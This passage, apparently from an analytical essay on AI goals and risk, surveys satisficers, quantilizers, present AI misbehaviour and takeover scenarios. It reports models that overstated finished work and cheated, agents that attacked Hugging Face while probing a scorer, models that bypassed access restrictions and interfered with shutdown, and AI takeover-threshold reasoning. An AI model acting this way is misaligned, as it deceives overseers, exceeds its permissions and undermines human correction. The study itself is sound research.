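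Armstrong answered that an agent with a capped goal is already a maximiser, since it maximises the capped amount. It has no use for a tenth paperclip but keeps trying to become surer that it has nine, so the certainty argument still applies. By the end of the exchange, he thought that he and his critic disagreed only about words. The choice still matters for safety, because a slight dislike of using resources can answer the certainty argument. It would leave an AI with a capped goal little reason to become a paperclip maximiser or to count its paperclips for ever.

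In *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), Armstrong describes a different problem. A target puts too few limits on how the AI reaches it. Suppose the purchasing AI wants a score of at least 90. It can just do the month's purchasing well, or it can also rewrite itself as a maximiser or take over the accounts department. All three plans meet the target, so the target gives it no reason to prefer the first. A commenter points out that such an AI might take whichever adequate plan its search finds first.

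Another commenter suggests making the AI consider its options in order of increasing effort and harmful side effects. An AI that wanted to darken a room would then think of the curtains first. It would consider launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and would almost certainly never get as far as considering a mission to destroy the sun. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as effort or harm, but the suggestion weakens Armstrong's 2011 conclusion that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers. His argument shows that becoming a maximiser can be an acceptable plan for a satisficer, and sometimes the only one, but not that a satisficer would choose that plan when it has an easy, ordinary way to reach its target.

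### Can an AI be reliably lazy?

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about laziness. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of their supplement, they imagine a person who hates doing more work than necessary. This person seems harmless until they see a way to create a hard-working servant who will do everything for them. A lazy AI might likewise build a more energetic one or, as *Can we just make it lazy?* suggests, cure its own laziness if that took little effort. As it grew more capable, it would also get more done with the same effort.

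A lazy AI would gain nothing from the servant if it counted the servant's work as its own. According to Arbital, the central problem in designing an AI that does a job without trying too hard is preventing it from building a second AI that tries very hard, even when building one would be easy. The design must also rule out smaller steps in the same direction, because an AI choosing among adequate plans may find it just as easy to take the top-ranked one as to pick one at random.

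Developers might try to train this restraint into an AI by penalising it whenever it does too much. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this would produce a "surface patch" that would fail as the AI became more capable and changed itself. They think planning that simply pushes towards a goal has a simpler, more stable structure than planning that pushes only a little and never builds anything that pushes harder. They present this as a lesson from research on the problem so far, but it is a prediction about minds that nobody has built. They also acknowledge that their analogies simplify a reason that is harder to convey.

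They also doubt that companies would want a lazy AI, because customers pay for persistence. But an AI can work hard for its customers and still be easy to satisfy in its own aims. The purchasing AI might negotiate tirelessly with suppliers and want nothing for itself beyond a good score. Commercial pressure doesn't obviously discourage this kind of contentment. It may be harder to preserve if, as the commenter in the 2026 debate expects, people ask AIs to make the world much better in whatever way they can. An AI would need some broad ambition to carry out such a request, even if it used that ambition well.

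### Designs that avoid maximising

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to want AIs that don't pursue their goals too hard. In its model, people can give an agent only an imperfect description of what they want. Unless that description is astronomically long, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it causes a catastrophe, and does worse than an agent with no description at all. If people limit the agent's capabilities enough, however, it can do better with the same description than without one.

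One way to limit an agent is to keep it close to what people ordinarily do. MIRI's *New paper: “Quantilizers”* (2015) describes one such design, the quantilizer, by the researcher Jessica Taylor. It starts with the actions a person might take in its place, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It then ranks them by expected value and picks at random from the top, such as the best 10%. A purchasing AI of this kind would choose at random among the best tenth of the contracts human buyers might sign.

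This limits the danger, because picking from the best 10% can make any action at most ten times as likely as it was for the human buyers. If they would choose a ruinous contract once in a million decisions, the AI would do so at most once in 100,000. Picking from the best 1% raises the limit to a hundred times the human risk. A satisficer could hand its work to a maximiser just because that would get good results, but a quantilizer would almost never do so if human buyers almost never would.

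The protection weakens when an AI makes many decisions in a row. If each decision can make a harmful step ten times as likely, six decisions can make a particular sequence of steps a million times as likely. Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions often have extremely good or bad results. *When to use quantilization* argues that this is a realistic worry for AIs with broad, independent jobs, because even ordinary actions can have enormous effects later. It describes simply imitating people as safer in theory for such jobs.

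Another approach is to give the AI's goal an upper limit as well as a lower one. Armstrong's *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017) describes a satisficer with such a goal. It has no direct reason to turn into a maximiser, because a maximiser might overshoot the upper limit. Armstrong says the design has no direct use, but it shows that an agent that doesn't maximise can also lack an incentive to start.

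The SatisfIA research project develops a related idea, the aspiration-based agent, which tries to make the expected total of some quantity *equal* to a target. Suppose such an agent has a target of four apples and can buy one or two packs of three. It can buy one pack two thirds of the time and two packs the rest of the time, for an average of 3 × 2/3 + 6 × 1/3 = 4. There are usually very few ways to get the most of something but many ways to hit a target, so the agent can choose among the ways to hit its target by other standards, such as how little it changes its surroundings.

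Hitting the right average isn't enough to make the agent safe. An agent told to return the Earth to its pre-industrial temperature might choose randomly between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the probabilities set so that the average temperature came out right. The SatisfIA researchers therefore have the agent look for moderate actions at each step. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the approach to several measures and gives the agent a range of acceptable results, without combining the measures into a single score.

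These designs are evidence that an agent can be capable without being a maximiser, but developers would have to build them on purpose. SatisfIA assumes that people write the agent's decision rule by hand and keep it separate from anything the agent learns, which rules out relying on a single large neural network. A misaligned AI's goals come from training, which isn't guaranteed to limit them so carefully.

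### Could a satisfied AI still kill people?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could die even if an AI's goals stayed limited. An AI satisfied with a single solar system might still want ours. It might see people as competitors for those resources, or as a threat. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. The AI might also kill people incidentally, because its projects would begin on Earth and the simplest way to start them might make the planet uninhabitable. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would enjoy what the AI had in mind for them if it did want to keep them around.

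They compare this with the way people have cleared chimpanzees' forests despite having plenty of land. The comparison fits an insatiable AI better than a satisfied one. An AI that already had enough would have no use for the chimpanzees' forest, so the danger is that it would destroy the forest before it had enough.

An AI might lose very little by sparing people. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, it would lose about 0.000000045% of the Sun's energy. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault wouldn't hand over merely because he could afford it. Yudkowsky is right that an AI wouldn't spare people just because it would lose little by doing so. But people already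 have their sunlight, so the AI would be taking something from them, and Arnault doesn't steal $77 from strangers. When an AI would gain so little from harming people, even a slight reluctance could be enough to protect them, but an AI that was completely indifferent to people would have none.

Most of these routes to disaster involve open defection, so they don't apply if the AI never defects openly. An AI that seized the solar system, or killed people to stop them building a rival, would plainly have turned on humanity. If it used a secret pathogen, people might not recognise the attack in time, but it would still be a takeover by force.

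Each danger can also arise without defection. An AI that needed a great deal of land or energy could buy it. One guarding against a rival could write accurate but unflattering assessments of proposed successors, or recommend strict licensing for new AI systems, which many people might welcome.

Incidental harm could arise in the same way. If an AI began to make the Earth uninhabitable, people would presumably object, and it would have to defect openly to continue. But they might have approved its power stations and mines one at a time, each for a good reason, and come to depend on their output. The AI could then do serious damage without disobeying anyone, just as a lawful industry can poison a river.

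## What do the unintended goals of present AI systems look like?

The unintended goals found in real AI systems mostly concern the task at hand, such as making work look finished. Researchers have not found a system with a goal as ambitious as filling a galaxy with paperclips. This fits the optimistic case fairly well. But the evidence is limited, and agents with one of the narrowest goals found have already carried out a serious attack.

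### Looking successful

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved when one researcher gave them long, difficult tasks. The models often stopped early and claimed to have finished. They tended to skip the trickier parts of a task, especially when it was hard to check whether they had done them. In their reports, they wrote at length about what they had done and said little about what they had left out. On very hard tasks, they quite commonly cheated without making this clear.

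These reports sometimes fooled other AIs that the researcher had asked to review the work, occasionally even when the reviewer knew what kind of cheating to look for. Yet when the researcher asked a model whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. An AI with a careful plan to deceive people would be unlikely to confess so readily.

Redwood Research calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking. It attributes most of the behaviour to a jumble of habits that scored well in training, and doubts that the models have a coherent misaligned goal or are deliberately sabotaging their work. The likely cause is that graders couldn't check difficult work properly, so they rewarded work that looked complete. The purchasing AI's flattering monthly reports would be a mild example.

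This is largely one researcher's experience, and an unusual one, because the researcher was pushing the models close to the limits of their ability, where misalignment is hard to distinguish from incompetence. The researcher expects people who closely supervise ordinary programming to see less of the problem, and gives a 70% chance that it will be much smaller within a year on tasks of similar difficulty. The researcher expects it to last longest where even experts disagree about whether the work is good.

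### A narrow goal and a serious attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without authorisation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). It reports that many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and the attack seems mainly to have been an attempt to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

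Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, who took part in the investigation, says in a summary that learning about the scorer was the most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

A passing score is about as modest a goal as an AI could have, yet these agents did serious harm in pursuit of one. Honest work on an impossible task would have earned them nothing, so even a small chance of cheating successfully was worth taking unless something else held them back. A supporter of satiation could reply that the agents did harm because developers left unsatisfied a want that was easy to satisfy. OpenAI could have promised full marks to any agent that honestly reported an impossible task, although agents might then have started calling difficult tasks impossible.

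Even "score-seeking" may be too simple a description. Some agents risked failing their own task by joining experiments to gather information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no obvious reason to do this unless it thought it had already lost, as some of these agents thought they had. METR's account of the agents' motives is also provisional, because it had to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts with AI tools that it describes as often unreliable.

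Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects. They look more like shortcuts than attempts to gain power, though the actions alone can't establish what the model was after.

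### Asking models what they want

A developer who hopes to satisfy an AI's wants could start by asking what they are. Redwood Research tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 in two informal trials of its satiation proposal. Each time, it showed the model a draft of the proposal and asked it a history question about the Stamp Act of 1765. The model could either have $50 donated to a charity of its choice, plus $5 for a good answer, or take a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In both trials, the model denied having the kind of preferences the draft described. It reluctantly picked the donation in one and declined to choose in the other.

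These trials show very little. In the first, the researcher had accidentally made the donation at least as good as the gamble, so the model's choice was no evidence of how it valued them. The model had also just read an essay about hidden motives it might have, and a summary of its reasoning included a denial that it was a reward-seeker, which the researcher took as a sign that it might have thought such motives unwelcome. Redwood Research had seen score-seeking mostly on long tasks that were hard to check, so an easy history question is also a poor test for it.

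Larger studies put thousands of questions to a model and look for a pattern in its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, the researchers estimated both an average value (μ) and a variance (σ²) for each outcome. The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then

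P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, for example, the model chooses x about 84% of the time. When a single set of values predicts nearly all of a model's choices, its preferences are consistent.

Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes produced a circle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. Over 60% of the time, the largest models named the option they valued most.

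Mazeika and colleagues then looked for signs of ambition by scoring each outcome for how much power it would give the AI. More capable models generally disliked gaining power by coercion, with some exceptions, but models of all sizes moderately favoured gaining it without coercion. An AI with these preferences would be unlikely to seize control but quite willing to accept it if offered.

The study also tested how much models care about the future, which affects how far an AI would go to protect something permanently. Models chose between $1,000 now and other amounts up to five years later. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a delayed reward loses value quickly at first and then more slowly. If a reward a year away is worth half as much as one today, a simple hyperbolic curve still gives a reward 100 years away about 1% of its immediate value. If the value instead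 halved every year, almost nothing would be left. However, choices about imaginary money over five years are weak evidence of how an AI would treat the next century.

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) are wary of drawing conclusions from such findings even about current models. They cite work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that challenges the idea that language models have stable preferences at all.

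### Do stated preferences affect behaviour?

A model can state consistent preferences without working harder to satisfy them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) mapped the preferences of seven models over matters such as government policies and the lives of people in different countries. The resulting rankings correctly predicted about 94% of choices not used to build them.

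The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations as entries in a competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was either high or low in the model's own ranking. A panel of AI judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

| What the researchers compared | How often the judges preferred the first |
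|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome with a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An explicit appeal to do well with no appeal | 76.8% |
| Telling the model it is "world-class" with telling it that it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome with no outcome | 40.5% |

Offering the models what they said they preferred made no reliable difference. They were able to produce better or worse work, since they responded to the other changes. This weakens the case for alarm about models' stated ambitions, but it also casts doubt on satiation, because a reward that developers chose by asking a model what it likes might not change its behavior. However, the models may just have doubted that the sponsor existed. And since none of the prizes was a high score or a longer life for the model, the result provides little evidence about score-seeking or self-preservation.

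*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in several economic games by comparing models' final-round choices with predictions based on their answers to questions. The mismatch was most consistent for the model's own monetary payoff, which makes it harder to know how much an AI wants for itself.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made models do the tasks they chose, so that the results didn't rely on stated preferences. In one experiment, 20 models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. They picked the short version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words into alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. Saving effort can't by itself explain this difference, because the tedious and creative tasks needed the same amount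 of output. Salib and Goldstein, who want to give AIs legal rights partly so that people can trade with them, helped to supervise the project.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They nearly always preferred questions that invited the kind of abstract reflection they produced when free to write anything, even over practical questions from real people. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. They would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only an estimated 14% of the time.

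When the researchers gave the models free time and a few software tools, Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while OpenAI's GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Wang and colleagues suggest that AIs, much like people, have private preferences that neither directly serve human aims nor threaten them. Most of those in the study would take few resources to satisfy. But the free-time sessions lasted at most ten turns, which left little room for ambitious projects, and a choice between two harmless tasks can't show whether a model also has much larger goals.

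The aversion to unwelcome truths could do more harm than a taste for fractals. A purchasing AI with this aversion might never tell a manager that his favourite supplier overcharges.

### Retirement and retraining

A model's preferences about being switched off could show whether it has goals beyond its current task. In 2025, Palisade Research tested whether models would let people shut them down before they had finished a task. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and several models interfered with the shutdown mechanism. The highest rate of interference was 97%, in trials where the model was explicitly told not to interfere.

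Even disobedience this serious isn't necessarily a sign of ambition. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its work may not be trying to keep running afterwards. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) similarly cautions that choosing to keep running in a test does not show that a model has a goal or motive of self-preservation.

One way to look for such a motive is to ask a model whether an AI should be replaced, once in the role of that AI and once in the role of its possible successor. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test that does this, giving the model the same performance figures for both AIs each time. If the model argues as the current AI that a 5% improvement isn't worth the disruption, but argues as the successor that it clearly is, the difference must come from the role, because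 the figures haven't changed. A third judgement, from a neutral position, helps to distinguish this bias from a close decision.

Mazeika and colleagues asked models about retraining by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse than smaller ones to having their strong preferences reversed. The researchers stress that this does not show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

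Redwood Research mentions that some existing models may prefer not to be retired, or may want to keep speaking publicly through a blog afterward. A blog may be easy to grant, since it costs almost nothing. But a company that had to keep an AI in service would have given up the power to replace it.

### What Anthropic reports about its models

Developers can examine their models far more closely than outsiders can, but they have a commercial interest in finding them safe. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 concludes that the model has no dangerous coherent misaligned goals and only limited misalignment in particular contexts. The company's August 2026 *Risk Report* judges it very unlikely that the models it covers have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic bases this judgement on its experience with earlier models, its training methods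 and its alignment tests. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their dispositions could change suddenly as they grow.

Even so, Anthropic's August report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" previously. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published at the start of September, explains that incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations had left the company more uncertain. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the "low" rating. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by the blogger thezvi, tentatively agrees with the same rating for a still newer model.

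*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the same blogger, thezvi, reports that the outside group METR questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk assessment but agreed that the risk is low. Anthropic had told Congress that its hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The post also relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that it later retreated from this claim.

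Tests before release can also miss important behaviours. *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 24-hour round of about a dozen assessments that Anthropic ran before letting its staff use the model widely. They found no coherent misaligned goals, but missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only once staff were using the model under monitoring.

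Anthropic's findings can be reconciled with Redwood Research's complaints. Both organizations deny that the models have coherent misaligned goals, but a model without such goals can still cheat and oversell its work. It can also have the mild preference for non-coercive power that Mazeika and colleagues found. We therefore can't infer from a low risk of catastrophe from today's models what would happen if people relied on similar models for decades.

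### Limited, or only patient?

A patient AI with ambitious goals would try to behave like one with limited goals until it had a good opportunity. Suppose people think there is a 5% chance that a model is patient and ambitious. They give it a test that an AI with limited goals would pass 99% of the time, and that the ambitious AI would pass 95% of the time because it usually knows what the testers want to see. If the model passes, the probability that it is ambitious falls only to about 4.8%.

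Current misbehaviour is untidy, which is somewhat reassuring. An AI carefully hiding a long-term plan would have little reason to draw attention to itself by skipping obvious parts of its work. But this evidence will get weaker as developers remove the misbehaviour that they and their customers notice. Redwood Research points out that companies favour training methods whose models behave well in use. That selection would also favour a model that learned to game its training and behave well elsewhere, and one reason a model might act this way is that it has a goal of gaining power later.

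Investigators can learn more from serious incidents than from tests, but only if they can work out what the agents would have done in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether agents would have been willing to behave even worse, and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

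Even a correct description of a model's goals could soon be out of date, because developers keep training their models. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately trained to value their own continued operation. In one test, one of these models played a university help-desk assistant during a move to a new system. It argued clearly for its own preservation but didn't refuse instructions or deceive anyone. Training can also improve a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues report that training a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly made it less politically biased, and that the change carried over to new situations.

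Attempts to correct a limited goal could also make it more ambitious. Suppose the manufacturer notices its purchasing AI's bias towards quick savings and starts judging each contract after a year. The AI might learn to choose better suppliers, but it might also learn to care about how its work will look in a year, which would give it a reason to influence the records the graders will use. Redwood Research worries that models could in this way come to pursue apparent success over longer and longer periods, until some concluded that takeover was the surest means of securing it.

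## How could an AI gain influence through ordinary service?

An AI can gain a good deal of influence by doing its job well. Suppose the purchasing AI has an excellent first year. The company gives it more computing time, lets it sign contracts worth up to $50,000 without approval and uses its reports to train new buyers. Each of these steps is sensible, and the AI has broken no rules, but some control has moved from the staff to the AI. If the change lasts, it is an influence transfer, meaning a lasting shift of resources, decisions or the shaping of beliefs from people to AI systems.

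### Resources, decisions and beliefs

An AI can't currently own anything legally, so it holds a resource like the computing time only in the sense that it decides how to use it. This kind of influence is easy to see and fairly easy to limit. The company can cut the computing budget at any time, and an AI that is switched off after each task has nothing to carry over to the next. An AI could build up much more if the law let it own property, as Salib and Goldstein recommend.

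An AI can gain control over decisions even while people make the final choice. Suppose 20 suppliers bid for a contract, and five of them offer quick savings. The AI puts three of those five on a shortlist and a manager picks one, so the contract goes to a supplier that offers quick savings whichever one she picks. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) explains such cases using the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. An AI that chooses the options and describes the trade-offs between them can gain real authority even if managers still sign everything.

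The manager could read all 20 bids herself, but then the AI would save her little time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent with wider permissions takes less effort to review, but more of its actions can go wrong. A person who oversees too many agents also gets tired and makes mistakes, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) compares this to the limit on how many staff one manager can supervise. If a manager can properly check 30 decisions a day and her AIs make 300, the AIs have real authority over most of them.

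An AI shapes beliefs whenever people rely on what it tells them. Christiano's *What failure looks like* contrasts persuading someone with helping them find out what is true. A system can learn to persuade by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work, but there is no such simple test of whether advice helped someone think well. If managers approve the purchasing AI's reports more readily when they emphasize quick savings, the AI may learn to emphasize them. New buyers who learn the trade from these reports may come to think that good purchasing means quick savings. They would then ask for quick savings themselves, so the AI wouldn't need to tilt the shortlist. The buyers would still hold this view even if the company withdrew the AI's budget or signing limit.

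Each kind of influence helps an AI gain the others. Its persuasive reports encourage managers to widen its permissions, and with wider permissions it needs a larger budget.

### A slow failure and a sudden one

Christiano's essay describes two ways this could go wrong across a whole society. In the slow failure, which he calls "going out with a whimper", people use powerful systems to pursue whatever they can measure. Police forces reduce reported crime instead of actual crime, and investors gain wealth on paper without gaining more control over real resources. For a while people notice the gaps and improve the measures. Eventually improving them becomes too complicated, so people hand the job to AI systems, which again pursue something measurable. No AI has to seek influence for this to happen, and much of the pressure comes from institutions.

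The sudden failure, "going out with a bang", starts with patterns of behaviour that increase their own influence. Christiano's examples are living organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Such patterns tend to spread because each gain in influence helps produce the next.

Training might create patterns like these by accident. Developers search through a vast number of possible behaviors and keep those that score well. A system that wants influence will score well if it understands that good scores bring influence, so developers can't use scores to distinguish it from a system that simply wants to do the task. Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen. Many different goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, and few goals match what the developers intended. But developers improve systems gradually, so they might arrive at one that does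 roughly the right thing while influence-seeking is still too crude to earn good scores. This protection weakens in more sophisticated systems, because a slightly stronger desire for influence could raise the score as much as a slightly better understanding of the task.

People would try to find and remove the influence-seekers. Christiano compares these efforts to an immune system, which works only while it can recognize what it is fighting. Once AIs could outthink human inspectors, the inspectors would have to be AIs too, and they could become influence-seekers in the same way. If people were good at catching small failures, they might not even see a medium-sized one that would warn them of a larger one.

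The influence-seekers stop cooperating with human institutions once people would be unable to recover if many automated systems failed together, because they then have more reason to compete for control of what comes after. Christiano expects this to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems stop behaving as intended, which makes the crisis worse, and more systems follow.

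He adds that people could meet a similar fate without any overt catastrophe if influence-seekers operated legally or relied on manipulation. The purchasing AI would gain its influence legally.

### Does it end with armies?

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that such stories obscure how they end. A Vox writer had taken the slow failure to mean that people would become irrelevant, and Shulman worried that readers would imagine a future in which no robot army ever seized control. He argued that if badly aligned AIs keep gaining influence, they eventually control or build the military forces that matter, and people can't then resist them even if everyone unites.

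Christiano largely accepted this description of the end. He said control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence, and called his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" an understatement. But he expected people to fail before AIs could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to lose than in a clean war. He also thought talk of armies could mislead people about which part of the problem is hard. In the slow failure, he expected developers to succeed in building AIs that avoid killing people. They might train AIs to take actions whose results people would find acceptable on video, but the videos would still look fine after people had lost the ability to steer their society.

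Shulman asked what would stop such an AI from tampering with the camera. Christiano answered that most tampering would leave early hints that a weaker AI could recognise, though he expected this defence to fail eventually. He agreed that a robot takeover would follow the slow failure, perhaps within about a year, because AI would be changing the world quickly by then.

Shulman doubted that the stage in between could last. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would go on to lose nearly all control of the future. He could imagine one exception, in which AIs took over some countries, such as the United States and China, while people in Japan kept control of their own AIs and robot army. Both kinds of state might then survive indefinitely.

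Other writers think a peaceful transfer could stay peaceful. *the moral argument for giving ais autonomy* describes a "peaceful human disempowerment", in which people's share of wealth, status and decisions falls without major violence and AIs do not later turn hostile. The blogger guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks the peace could last because AIs that owned property would respect human property to keep their own safe. Similarly, the other 49 American states could confiscate Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth and win any war that followed, but they refrain mainly because this would frighten every other owner and wreck the economy. On this view, people would be safe even once human labour had become worthless.

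This argument depends on AIs developing gradually and in large numbers. A single AI that suddenly became far more powerful than everyone else would have no other owners to worry about. guive puts the chance of AI research speeding itself up explosively at only 5–10%, but accepts that European settlers took everything in Tasmania, where they shared no legal system with the inhabitants and were far better armed. The argument also covers only people's property. People living beside much richer AIs might keep their houses and savings but have almost no say in anything else, unlike Alaska's citizens, who elect senators.

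A transfer would stay peaceful as long as the AIs' chance of winning a fight was below the takeover threshold, the point above which attacking becomes worthwhile for them. Suppose AIs together hold 60% of the world's resources, value resources in direct proportion to their amount and would lose everything if they attacked and failed. Peace gives them 60% of what a successful takeover would, so they would attack only if their chance of success were above 60%. If they held 99%, they would need a chance above 99%. The richer they become, the less they stand to gain by fighting. The most dangerous case is AIs with little wealth but a great deal of military power. If they owned 10% of the world's resources and operated most of its weapons, they might have a 90% chance of winning, when any chance above 10% would make an attack worthwhile.

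AIs whose share is growing have even less reason to fight, because they can get most of the rest by waiting. But this changes if people try to stop them. Suppose AIs hold 60% and expect to reach 99% peacefully, and people then adopt a plan to take back most of what they gave away, leaving the AIs with 10%. The chance of winning at which fighting becomes worthwhile for the AIs falls from 99% to 10%, so the plan itself would make a safe situation dangerous.

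In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Christiano said he expected that AIs would by default run most of the militaries that matter, so an attempt to switch them off could end in violence, or in AIs manipulating people into changing their minds. But he thought it more likely that people would hardly push back. He compared them to a very rich person whose instructions never seemed to have any effect, and who couldn't find out what was happening or whom to hold responsible.

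So a transfer without open defection could last a very long time, but perhaps only because people never seriously tried to reverse it. If they did try, Shulman's objection would apply, because the outcome would depend on who controlled the weapons.

### How much can an agent keep for itself?

Economists have long studied what happens when a person, the principal, relies on an agent who knows more. The principal may not know what the agent is like before hiring it (adverse selection) or may not see what it does afterwards (moral hazard). *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents, which create both problems. An agent may have read documents that its supervisor hasn't, its plans are hard to work out from its internal numbers, and its explanations may leave things out.

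An agent that knows more than its principal, the person or company it works for, can often earn more than the job would otherwise require. Suppose a company rewards an AI with computing time that the AI can use as it likes. Checking a supplier carefully uses 12 hours of this time, while a careless check uses none. A careful check leads to a good contract 90% of the time and a careless one 30% of the time. The company sees only whether the contract turns out well, so it offers a bonus for good contracts. Care raises the chance of a bonus by 60 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 20 hours to make care worthwhile (0.6 × 20 = 12). With a 20-hour bonus, a careful AI earns 18 hours on average (0.9 × 20) and uses 12. The extra 6 hours are an agency rent, which is what an agent gains beyond what is needed to hire it because its principal can't fully observe or replace it.

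The company could reduce this rent by measuring results better. If a careless check led to an apparently good contract only 10% of the time, a bonus of 15 hours would be enough, and the rent would fall to 1.5 hours. Competition from a rival AI would also help, since the rival might accept a smaller bonus or give something up for the chance to do the work.

The economist Robin Hanson relies on this theory in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, his reply to Christiano. He argues that rents should grow roughly in line with the activity that produces them. If AIs help people do twice as much, people may lose about twice as much to imperfect service, and AIs may gain about twice as much in rents, but people still come out ahead. Hanson understands Christiano to predict that people will lose so much to their agents that they end up far worse off, and he knows of nothing in the literature that supports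 this.

The literature also doesn't show that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Its models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, yet those agents typically earn modest rents. Hanson suspects that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers to manage the kingdom would do better with more capable ones, and he thinks anyone who believes AI is different needs to argue for it. He does accept a separate worry that AIs paid for their work could save their earnings and eventually own most of the world's capital.

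Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They asked Christiano whether his story required enormous rents, and he said it didn't. In his view, ordinary rents would make AIs richer as a group, and people would then share the world with a powerful competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which may make Americans richer in absolute terms while reducing their share of influence. People would become poorer only if the competition led to conflict or a race for scarce resources.

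On this reading, Hanson and Christiano hardly contradict each other. Agency theory can be used to estimate how much an agent can earn on a job, but it doesn't cover what the agent does with those earnings. The advisers might serve the child monarch excellently every year and still own most of the kingdom by the time the monarch is forty.

Carlier and Davidson also doubt that the literature covers agents much cleverer than their principals. They searched extensively and consulted several specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that a model without this assumption would be easy to write. In such a model, someone might reward an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, unaware that one way of doing it would kill everyone. The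 disaster follows so directly from the person's ignorance that economists may have seen little point in studying it. Small rents in the existing models are therefore weak evidence that rents would be small when people don't know what their agents can do.

The size of the rents also depends heavily on the details of each model. Carlier and Davidson expect rents to be larger when tasks are harder and monitoring is weaker. They expect competition between AIs to reduce rents, because copying an AI is far easier than training another person.

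### Newer theories of AI agents

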